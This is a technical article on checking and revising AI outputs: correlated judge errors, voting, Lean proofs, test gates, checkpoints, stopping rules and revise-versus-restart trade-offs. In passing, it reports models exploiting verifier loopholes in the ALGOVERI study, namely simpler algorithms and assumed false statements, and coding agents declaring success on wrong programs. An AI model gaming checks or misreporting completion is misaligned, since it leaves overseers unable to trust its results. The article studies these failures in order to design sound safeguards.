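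A checker's weaknesses tend to be concentrated in particular tasks. Gao and colleagues ran coding agents on 24 historical bugs, and with one 32-billion-parameter model, their test-based check approved six wrong results, all for the same two bugs. A low average false acceptance rate can therefore hide a few tasks whose tests miss the same mistake every time. On those tasks, a long series of attempts is very likely to produce a wrong result that passes.

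### Asking a second checker

One remedy is to accept an answer only if two checkers approve it. If their errors are independent, the probability that both accept a wrong answer is the product of their false acceptance rates. Gao and colleagues write the general case as

*a*₁*a*₂ + *D*

where *D* is the excess due to shared errors. The table shows the effect when each checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and all correct ones, and the model is right on 5% of attempts.

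| Shared errors (*D*) | Wrong answers that both accept | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 2.25% | 70% |
| 0.0475 (identical errors) | 5% | 51% |

A second independent checker raises the share of correct answers from 51% to 95%. If *D* is 0.02, however, the second checker accepts 45% of the wrong answers that the first accepted, and more than half of that gain disappears. The loss is this large because *D*, though small, is eight times the product *a*₁*a*₂ to which it is added.

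Gao and colleagues measured this dependence for three small models that judged 2,700 Python programs. To compare the models fairly, the researchers had each one accept the 70% of programs it rated highest. The share of accepted programs that were wrong was 5.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, 4.1% for Qwen2.5-14B and 24.0% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

The two Qwen judges made many of the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.64 between their acceptances of wrong programs. Based on the published rates, each judge accepted roughly a tenth of the wrong programs. If their mistakes were independent, about 1% of the wrong programs would have passed both judges, but about 7% did. *D* was 0.060, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.133. These estimates are imprecise because the programs came from only 30 tasks.

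Pairing Qwen2.5-14B with DeepSeek lowered the correlation to 0.02, but this was of little use because DeepSeek was a poor judge. Of the programs it accepted, 24% were wrong. A judge that accepted programs at random would have had an error rate of about 30%, which is not much higher, because about 30% of all the programs were wrong. Such a judge would also be independent of every other judge, yet it would add no information. When each judge accepted 75% of programs instead of 70%, all three pairs shared more errors than chance would explain. Choosing judges from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will be accurate or that their errors will be independent.

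Another remedy is to check the same answer several times and take the majority verdict. If the checks are independent and each is right at least two-thirds of the time, Lu's theorem limits the majority's error to e^(−*N*/18) for *N* checks, so 83 checks are enough to bring it below 1%. But the checks have to be that accurate on every answer, and a judge accepts some wrong answers most of the time.

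Iyengar had eight model judges assess solutions by Llama 3.1 70B to the MATH-500 competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong solutions were accepted by at least six of the judges. Iyengar then compared a single verdict from a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine verdicts. On MATH-500, the majority vote accepted more correct answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%). The acceptance rate rose proportionally more for wrong answers, so a slightly smaller share of the accepted answers were correct. The extra verdicts changed the final success rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

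The same procedure worked on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Taking the majority of nine verdicts reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct answers by 7%. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64. Verdicts on wrong answers were evidently split more often on this test, so a majority vote could correct some of the mistaken ones. But when a verdict took as much compute as a new answer, always collecting nine was never the best use of the budget.

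Because the best mixture of attempts and checks varies so much between tasks, Iyengar proposes estimating it from a small set of problems with known answers. On new problems, the resulting plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Like estimating the repair and harm rates of revision, this requires a developer to check a sample of answers first, but not to check every answer by hand.

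### Proofs, and what they prove

A checker that never accepts a wrong answer (*a* = 0) removes the ceiling, because every accepted answer is correct, however small *p* is. On an unsolvable problem, the program runs out of attempts instead of submitting a wrong answer. False rejections only increase the average number of attempts, to 1/[*p*(1 − *r*)]. Formal proof checkers such as Lean come closest to this ideal, and large-scale search has been most productive in mathematics.

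On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so the published results cover roughly one in eleven. At that rate, a checker that accepted 5% of the failures would have let through about one wrong result for every two correct ones.

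About 45% of the 722 math manuscripts OpenAI released came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The rest depended on human readers. OpenAI said that results without formal proofs might contain mistakes (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). Within a day it had withdrawn three manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). This doesn't give an error rate, since few of the papers can have been read carefully by then. But Lean immediately catches an invalid step, such as a wrong sign, that a tired referee may miss.

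For a smaller set of results in August 2026, OpenAI formalised the proofs before publication. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model produced the mathematical arguments, and that OpenAI helped formalise them in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a given formal statement. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, points out that in some systems a language model also writes that statement, so the most rigorous checker available depends on an unchecked translation of the problem. A statement can also be true but incomplete. If the task is to find every number whose square is 4, a proof that 2² = 4 is valid but misses −2. Lean can verify that no solution is missing, but only if the formal statement includes that claim.

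A mistake in translating a hard theorem into Lean can make it trivial to prove. Suppose the theorem is about all functions with two properties, and the mistake makes those properties contradict each other. No function then has both, so any claim about all such functions is automatically true, and Lean will accept a proof a few lines long. That proof is correct for the formal version but doesn't prove the original theorem.

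Repeated attempts make the checker more likely to accept a proof of the wrong theorem if the program can change the statement between attempts. When 1% of attempts prove the intended theorem and 2% prove an accidentally easier one, two-thirds of the accepted proofs are of the wrong theorem, just as with a weak test suite. The remedy is to settle the statement before the search begins. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and a mathematician has to check it only once, however many proofs the model attempts.

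## Gates, checkpoints and stopping rules

If the software running the agent lets every new version of a program overwrite the last one, even a good test suite may reveal an error only after the correct version is gone. Gao and colleagues therefore propose a procedure that the software enforces regardless of what the model does. Each round has five steps.

1. Run a named set of tests on the current program and store the results with fingerprints of the program and the tests. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file's contents, which in practice changes whenever the file does.
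2. Before using a result, compare its fingerprints with those of the current program and tests. If they differ, discard the result or run the tests again.
3. Ask the model for exactly one of three actions: keep the program, replace it with a patch, or give up and explain why.
4. Test any patch before accepting it. If it fails this gate, keep the current program or go back to the checkpoint, the last version that passed.
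5. Stop if the accepted program meets the completion rule. Otherwise start another round, as long as the budget allows.

The second step blocks outdated reports like the one that led a model to restore the old bug in the cipher exercise. The third step treats a reply that says the work is done but includes no code as a decision to keep the current program.

Gao and colleagues checked how many of the harmful revisions in their frozen experiment these rules would have stopped. The 7B model had broken 19 correct programs and the 14B model 69. Rejecting outdated reports and treating replies without code as "keep" would have reduced these numbers to 2 and 33. A gate with additional tests would have stopped all 19 harmful revisions by the 7B model and all but two of the 69 by the 14B model. However, the replay could not reveal any harm from rejecting outdated reports, because the experiment had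 attached them only to correct programs, which needed no repair.

Software can enforce the fingerprint check and the three permitted actions without assessing whether the code is correct, but the gate does have to assess this, and any bad code it wrongly accepts still gets through. Gao and colleagues also released StateSeal, a program that implements the procedure. It passed all 35 of its fault-injection tests, which is evidence that it follows the rules, but not that it helps agents fix more bugs.

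### How strict to make the gate

A strict gate accepts a new version only if it passes every test. A looser gate accepts it if it passes every test the old version passed. Suppose a program fails four tests, and a revision fixes three of them without breaking any others. The looser gate accepts the revision, but the strict gate rejects it, so the model has to start again from the program with four failures.

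The looser gate suits large programs, where progress is usually piecemeal, but it can also block useful work. Replacing a program's central data structure may break a dozen passing tests until the agent updates the rest of the code. A developer can let the agent make several edits on a separate copy and apply the gate only at the end, but then more work is lost if the result fails.

*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) builds the looser rule into training. The model receives a faulty program and one test that the program fails. It earns a reward only if its revision passes that test and every test the original program passed, including hidden tests that the model never sees. This training is meant to lower the harm rate β, whereas a gate discards damaged versions without changing β.

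### Choosing when to stop

Gao and colleagues tried several stopping rules on the 900 forced-revision runs they had already recorded. In each run, a rule accepted the first of the three revisions to meet its condition, or no revision if none met it.

| Condition for stopping | Runs with an accepted program | Accepted programs that were wrong | Runs with a correct program accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
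| The model declares success | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% |
| It declares success and the visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% |
| It declares success and the additional tests pass | 77.8% | 0% | 77.8% |
| The additional tests pass | 78.8% | 0% | 78.8% |

The model declared success almost every time, so the first rule nearly always accepted the first revision. Adding the visible tests raised the average number of revisions from 1.03 to 1.55 and increased the share of runs that delivered a correct program by 7.5 percentage points. The later revisions helped here because the tests determined which runs needed them. Once the additional tests were in place, the model's declaration provided no benefit and lost a few correct programs.

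There were no wrong acceptances, but with only 30 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9.5%. The additional tests also came from the same benchmark as the hidden tests used to determine correctness, so both sets may miss the same errors.

One stricter rule also required the feedback behind each revision to describe the version being revised. It accepted a program in only 38.4% of runs, about half as many as the same rule without that requirement, probably because the experiment deliberately gave half of the runs outdated feedback or none. A working system could avoid most of this loss by rerunning the tests.

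### The guarded trial

Gao and colleagues also ran a prospective trial, because a replay can't show how a model would have behaved with the gate in place from the start. Qwen2.5-7B worked on the 27 tasks from the frozen experiment, five times from a correct program and five times from a wrong one, with up to three steps per run. In the unguarded runs, the software accepted every patch it could read. In the guarded runs, it checked that feedback was current, accepted patches only if they passed the additional tests, and kept a checkpoint.

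| Outcome | Unguarded | Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs broken, out of 135 | 13 | 0 |
| Wrong programs repaired, out of 135 | 100 | 93 |
| Runs declared complete with a correct program, out of 270 | 219 | 211 |
| Runs declared complete with a wrong program, out of 270 | 1 | 0 |

The guarded loop did not meet the criterion that Gao and colleagues had preregistered. The criterion required significantly fewer wrong completions than the unguarded loop, which was practically impossible to show because the unguarded loop produced only one. It also required the results to rule out a loss of more than five percentage points in correct completions. The observed loss was 3.0 points, but the 95% confidence interval extended to a loss of 8.5 points.

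Even the fall from 13 broken programs to none could be due to chance (*p* = 0.25), because all 13 came from three of the 27 tasks. The strict gate may have caused the lost repairs, because the software discarded any patch that fixed only part of a fault and the model had to start again from the original program.

Taken at face value, the figures imply that the gate's value depends on how often the starting program is correct. The gate prevented 13 losses per 135 correct programs and seven repairs per 135 wrong ones. At these rates, it leaves more correct programs at the end if more than 35% of the starting programs are correct, since 7/(7 + 13) = 0.35. It would help an agent that usually gets its first draft right, but an agent that rarely does might do better revising freely, at least until a program passes.

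### Trials on real repositories

Gao and colleagues then tested the procedure on 24 historical bugs from nine Python projects. The agents could search, edit and test the code, with a limit of 15 actions and three source revisions per run. Four models each made 288 runs, half with the full procedure and half without.

| Model | Without the procedure: correct / wrong completions | With the procedure: correct / wrong completions |
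|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 3 / 0 | 3 / 6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 |

Only 27 of the 1,152 runs ended with an accepted program, so the trials can't show whether the procedure helps. For three of the models, nearly all runs ran out of actions before a program was accepted. The procedure did meet the requirement that it reduce correct completions by no more than five percentage points, but this means little because the agents without it completed at most 2.1% of their runs correctly.

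The last two models may have completed more runs with the procedure because it added a second way to complete one. Without the procedure, a run counted as complete only if the agent submitted its work, whereas the procedure could also complete a run by accepting a checkpoint. Some agents may have fixed the bug but run out of actions before submitting. A further experiment with Devstral switched the parts of the procedure on and off separately. The completion rule had the largest apparent effect, though that effect was not statistically significant.

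In another experiment, varying the maximum number of revisions from one to eight had no clear effect. The agents proposed so few changes that they rarely reached the limit, so this result doesn't show that longer loops are useless. Stronger agents now complete many such tasks, and repeating the trials with them would be much more informative.

### Stopping on a judge's votes

When there are no tests, the only available checker may be a model. Wu and colleagues designed a stopping rule for this case, called VRR-Stop (for "verify, repair, repeat"). A judge votes on each answer eight times, and the program uses the votes to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The first estimate is the model's usual accuracy. If *S* of the *M* votes are to accept, then

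new odds = old odds × [(1 − *r*)/*a*]ˢ × [*r*/(1 − *a*)]ᴹ⁻ˢ

where *a* and *r* are the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates. The program revises the answer if the resulting probability is below the break-even accuracy α/(α + β), and submits it otherwise. After a revision, it adjusts the probability *b* to *b*(1 − β) + (1 − *b*)α and collects new votes.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B judged its own answers to GSM8K's grade-school math problems. Its first answers were correct 70% of the time. As a judge, it accepted 36% of wrong answers and rejected 18% of correct ones. At these rates, a first answer accepted by four of eight votes has a 27% chance of being correct. The chance rises to 75% with five votes and 96% with six. One vote changes the estimate this much because the calculation assumes the eight votes are independent. If the judge tends to repeat its mistakes, the estimates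 are too extreme.

These figures come from the stress test described earlier, in which Wu and colleagues altered the reviser's copy of each problem. The break-even accuracy in that test was only 29%, so the rule would allow revision only if the first answer received four votes or fewer. Under ordinary conditions, the break-even accuracy was 95%, so even an answer with a 75% chance of being correct would have been worth revising.

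The rule can still go wrong on individual problems. In one case, the model correctly answered that a service charging every ten minutes would cost $75, but only four of the eight votes accepted this. In the reviser's altered copy of the problem, the service charged every 17 minutes, so the reviser changed the answer to $40, which six votes accepted. With the rates above, VRR-Stop would revise the correct answer and then submit the wrong one, with an estimated 81% chance that it was correct.

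The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. It also includes VRR-Guard, a fallback for when the judge is unreliable.

| Model and conditions | No revision | Five forced revisions | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered problems | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, altered problems | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
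| Mistral 7B, altered problems | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, altered problems | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

On altered problems with Qwen2.5-3B, VRR-Stop scored 60.6 percentage points higher than five forced revisions, mostly because the forced revisions lowered accuracy so much. Its advantage over not revising at all was 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 4.8, so it may have had none. It clearly beat the 69.0% accuracy of a simpler rule that stopped as soon as most votes accepted an answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, VRR-Stop never revised, so its accuracy was the same as with no revision.

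Under ordinary conditions, five unconditional revisions raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, slightly higher than VRR-Stop achieved. The difference is about six problems out of 200 and could be chance, but the result shows that a stopping rule isn't automatically better than a fixed number of rounds. When revision seldom turns a correct answer wrong, the rule has little to prevent, and it sometimes stops before a wrong answer has been repaired.

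### When the judge can't tell right from wrong

VRR-Stop failed badly with Llama 3 8B because that judge accepted 39% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones. The program estimates *a* and *r* without an answer key by looking for two groups of answers, one that the judge usually accepts and one that it usually rejects. Here the two groups were almost indistinguishable. The program estimated that the judge rejected 8% of correct answers, when the real figure was 61%. It therefore treated rejections as strong evidence of a mistake, which led to correct answers being spoiled. More data made the estimate worse, as it fell from 27% with 120 answers to 8% with 300.

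VRR-Guard doesn't need these estimates. It keeps the first answer unless a later version gets at least five more votes out of eight. Even a nearly useless judge rarely produces such a large lead by chance. Wu and colleagues calculate that with the Llama judge, a wrong answer would replace a correct one about 0.6% of the time per round. Choosing the version with the most votes, without requiring a lead, was 45 points less accurate than VRR-Guard.

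The drawback of this caution is that good revisions also have to win by five votes. Under ordinary conditions, VRR-Guard gained 7 points over no revision, about half the gain from five unconditional rounds. Wu and colleagues chose the margin of five by comparing margins from zero to eight on the same data they used to evaluate the method, so the method may do somewhat worse on other data.

Wu and colleagues suggest choosing between the two rules by having the judge vote on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong. If the judge accepts right and wrong answers at about the same rate, VRR-Guard is the safer choice. A developer with such a set can also measure *a* and *r* directly instead of estimating them without labels.

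### How often to check

Checking after every step of a long task can take a lot of computation, but checking only at the end means that an early mistake wastes all the work after it. Zhao and colleagues, who derived the bounds on voting at every step, also work out the best spacing between checks. Suppose each step goes wrong independently with probability ε, and a perfect check takes as much computation as *c* steps. The program checks after every *k* steps and, if the check fails, repeats the segment from the last checkpoint.

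A segment succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so it takes (1 − ε)⁻ᵏ tries on average. Each try costs *k* + *c*, and a task of *n* steps has *n*/*k* segments, which gives an expected total cost of

(*n*/*k*)(*k* + *c*)(1 − ε)⁻ᵏ

Setting the derivative to zero gives *k*(*k* + *c*) = *c*/β′, where β′ = −log(1 − ε), which is close to ε when errors are rare. If *c* is small compared with *k*, the best spacing is therefore approximately

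*k*\* ≈ √(*c*/ε)

If each check takes four times as much time or compute, the program should space checks about twice as far apart. Engineers have long used a similar rule to decide how often a computer should save its work in case it crashes.

Zhao and colleagues tested the full formula with GPT-6 Astra on the chains of sixteen calculations described earlier, where the error rate was 4.9% per step. The table gives the expected number of model calls, calculated from the formula.

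| Steps between checks | Check costs 1 call | Check costs 4 calls | Check costs 16 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 84 | 286 |
| 2 | 27 | 53 | 159 |
| 4 | 24 | 39 | 98 |
| 8 | 27 | 36 | 72 |
| 16 | 38 | 45 | 71 |

As predicted, the spacing that used the fewest calls in the experiment was 4 steps when checks had low overhead, 8 when it was medium and 16 when it was high. The last match is weaker evidence for the formula, which predicts almost the same number of calls for 8 and 16 steps at that overhead. For four-step segments with the lowest-overhead check, the formula predicted 24.4 calls and the experiment measured 24.2. The square-root approximation gives intervals of about 5, 9 and 18 steps, which is slightly too long when checks have high overhead.

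Zhao and colleagues then fixed their choice of policy in advance and tested it on 100 new chains. With a check every four steps, one chain failed, and each chain used the equivalent of 25.2 calls on average. Without checks, about half of these chains fail. Voting fifteen times at every step also prevented failures in the small trial described earlier, but it takes 240 calls per chain, nearly ten times as many.

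The comparison favours checking because the checker was a conventional program that could calculate the correct result of each segment. The prices in the table were hypothetical, and a user with such a program wouldn't need the model. In real work, the formula is most useful when a check takes a fixed amount of time, as with a test suite that runs for ten minutes however much code has changed. If a person has to read every line, longer segments take longer to check. When checking time is strictly proportional to length, waiting saves nothing and the best policy is to check every step.

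### Revise or start afresh

With a reliable gate, a bad revision cannot replace a correct answer, so the choice between revising and starting again depends on the success rate per unit of compute. Revision is the better use of the next call if its repair rate α, divided by the compute it requires, exceeds the success rate *p* of a fresh attempt, divided by the compute that attempt requires. Both rates have to apply to the problems still unsolved, which are harder than average. A revision also tends to have a longer prompt, because it includes the failed answer and the feedback.

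The evidence from small models favours starting again over revising a failed program. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* found that models copy too much from their failed programs. When models saw their previous attempt, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Showing them solutions to other tasks had no measurable effect, so the longer prompt wasn't the problem. Compared with a single attempt, revision with test feedback appeared to raise the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate by 12.2 percentage points, but fresh attempts raised it by about 18 points.

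Seeing a failed program hurt better models less. The drop was 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of the tasks at its first attempt and 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. A better model's failures may be closer to a working program, which would explain the pattern. The trend suggests that stronger models might gain from revising, but it comes from only six configurations, and no model had more than seven billion parameters.

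Formal verification is a tougher test. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write 77 textbook algorithms and proofs that software could check. Each task came in Dafny and Verus, which automate much of the proof, and in Lean. Over 15 rounds of revision, Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny, to 56%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, stopped improving after three or four rounds.

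For GPT-OSS-120B, the study also compared chains of revisions with fresh attempts, giving both the same total number of answers. Revision was no better than starting again in any of the three languages, and long chains were often worse. In Dafny, one chain of 15 rounds solved 21% of the tasks on average, while ten separate chains together solved 44%, so new starts kept finding solutions after further revision had stopped helping.

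Gemini's improvement is good evidence that a strong model can use error messages over many rounds, but the study didn't give Gemini the same number of fresh attempts, so it can't show that revision was the better choice. Some of the accepted programs also implemented a simpler algorithm than the task requested, or exploited a feature that lets a programmer assume a false statement. Only 40% of Gemini's Dafny answers passed when a model judge also checked that they used the requested algorithm.

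Arimbur compared revision with repeated sampling on larger models. On HumanEval's short exercises, each model could either revise up to four times or make five fresh attempts.

| Model | Revision | Fresh attempts | Tokens for revision | Tokens for fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |
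| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |

The success rates are consistent with stronger models benefiting more from revision, but the differences are small. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference is four exercises out of 164. The comparison also mixes the effect of revision with that of temperature, because the models revised at temperature 0 and made fresh attempts at 0.8.

The token counts are misleading because the revision loop stopped at the first program that passed, while the method using fresh attempts generated five programs for every exercise, including those the model had already solved. A system with a checker would stop at the first success with either method. By a rough calculation from Arimbur's figures, Llama 3.3 70B would then have used about 70,000 tokens on fresh attempts, fewer than the 112,000 it used on revision.

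### Useful advice without the old program

A new attempt can still use what was learned from the failure. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for a simulated robot arm to lift and stack cubes. They allowed up to five retries for each of 252 failed programs, returning the cubes to their original positions before each retry.

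| Method | Failures recovered within five retries |
|---|---|
| Edit the failed program, with advice | 21.4% |
| Write a new program, without advice | 68.3% |
| Write a new program, with advice matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| Write a new program, with advice for a different failure | 86.1% |
| Write a new program, with the same advice every time | 86.1% |

The advice consisted of short instructions, such as to grasp an object before lifting it. It helped whether or not it matched the failure, so most of its value probably came from general information about the task. A user could supply this information at the start. When Aphale and Singh did so on 700 new scenes, first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%, although they also changed another part of the prompt. After six attempts, this method had solved 92.4% of the scenes, about the same as giving advice only after a failure.

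Editing may have done poorly partly because its instructions were different, so the 64-point gap between editing and rewriting with matched advice may not be due entirely to the harm from seeing the old program. The advice could also be wrong for a new task. When a task required the robot to grip a nut by its rim, instructions to grip objects at the centre lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

These cubes were returned to their starting state, so restarting took little work. Restarting is far less attractive for an agent that has spent hours on a large codebase, because it would throw away working parts along with the faulty one. With a checkpoint, the agent can instead abandon its latest idea and try a different one from the last good version.

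### Returns by round

Most of the benefit of revision comes early. For the seven models Arimbur tested, the first two revisions produced 76% to 95% of the gain from four. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the MBPP exercises rose from 63.8% to 86.8% after one revision, 91.8% after two and 93.8% after four. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) found that the first three or four rounds accounted for most of the achievable gains in writing code, writing tests and translating between programming languages. It also found that the design of the feedback and the surrounding software mattered more than the choice among the low-cost models tested.

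The kind of error affects how soon revision stops helping. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, models eventually repaired about 77% of errors involving undefined names but only 45% of errors where the program ran but gave the wrong result. An error message identifies an undefined name directly, whereas fixing a wrong result may require a different method. Harder problems can also justify more rounds. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on ten difficult programming problems and found that success leveled off only after the eighth round. They also found that reasoning models gained more from feedback than non-reasoning ones.

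Diminishing returns from revision alone don't justify restarting, because fresh attempts also yield less over time as the easy problems are solved first. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, about half of the attainable gain came from the first two retries, and the seventh and eighth added almost nothing. To choose a limit, a developer would need to compare the next revision with a fresh attempt on the problems that remain. Studies that report only the gain from each round of revision don't make that comparison.
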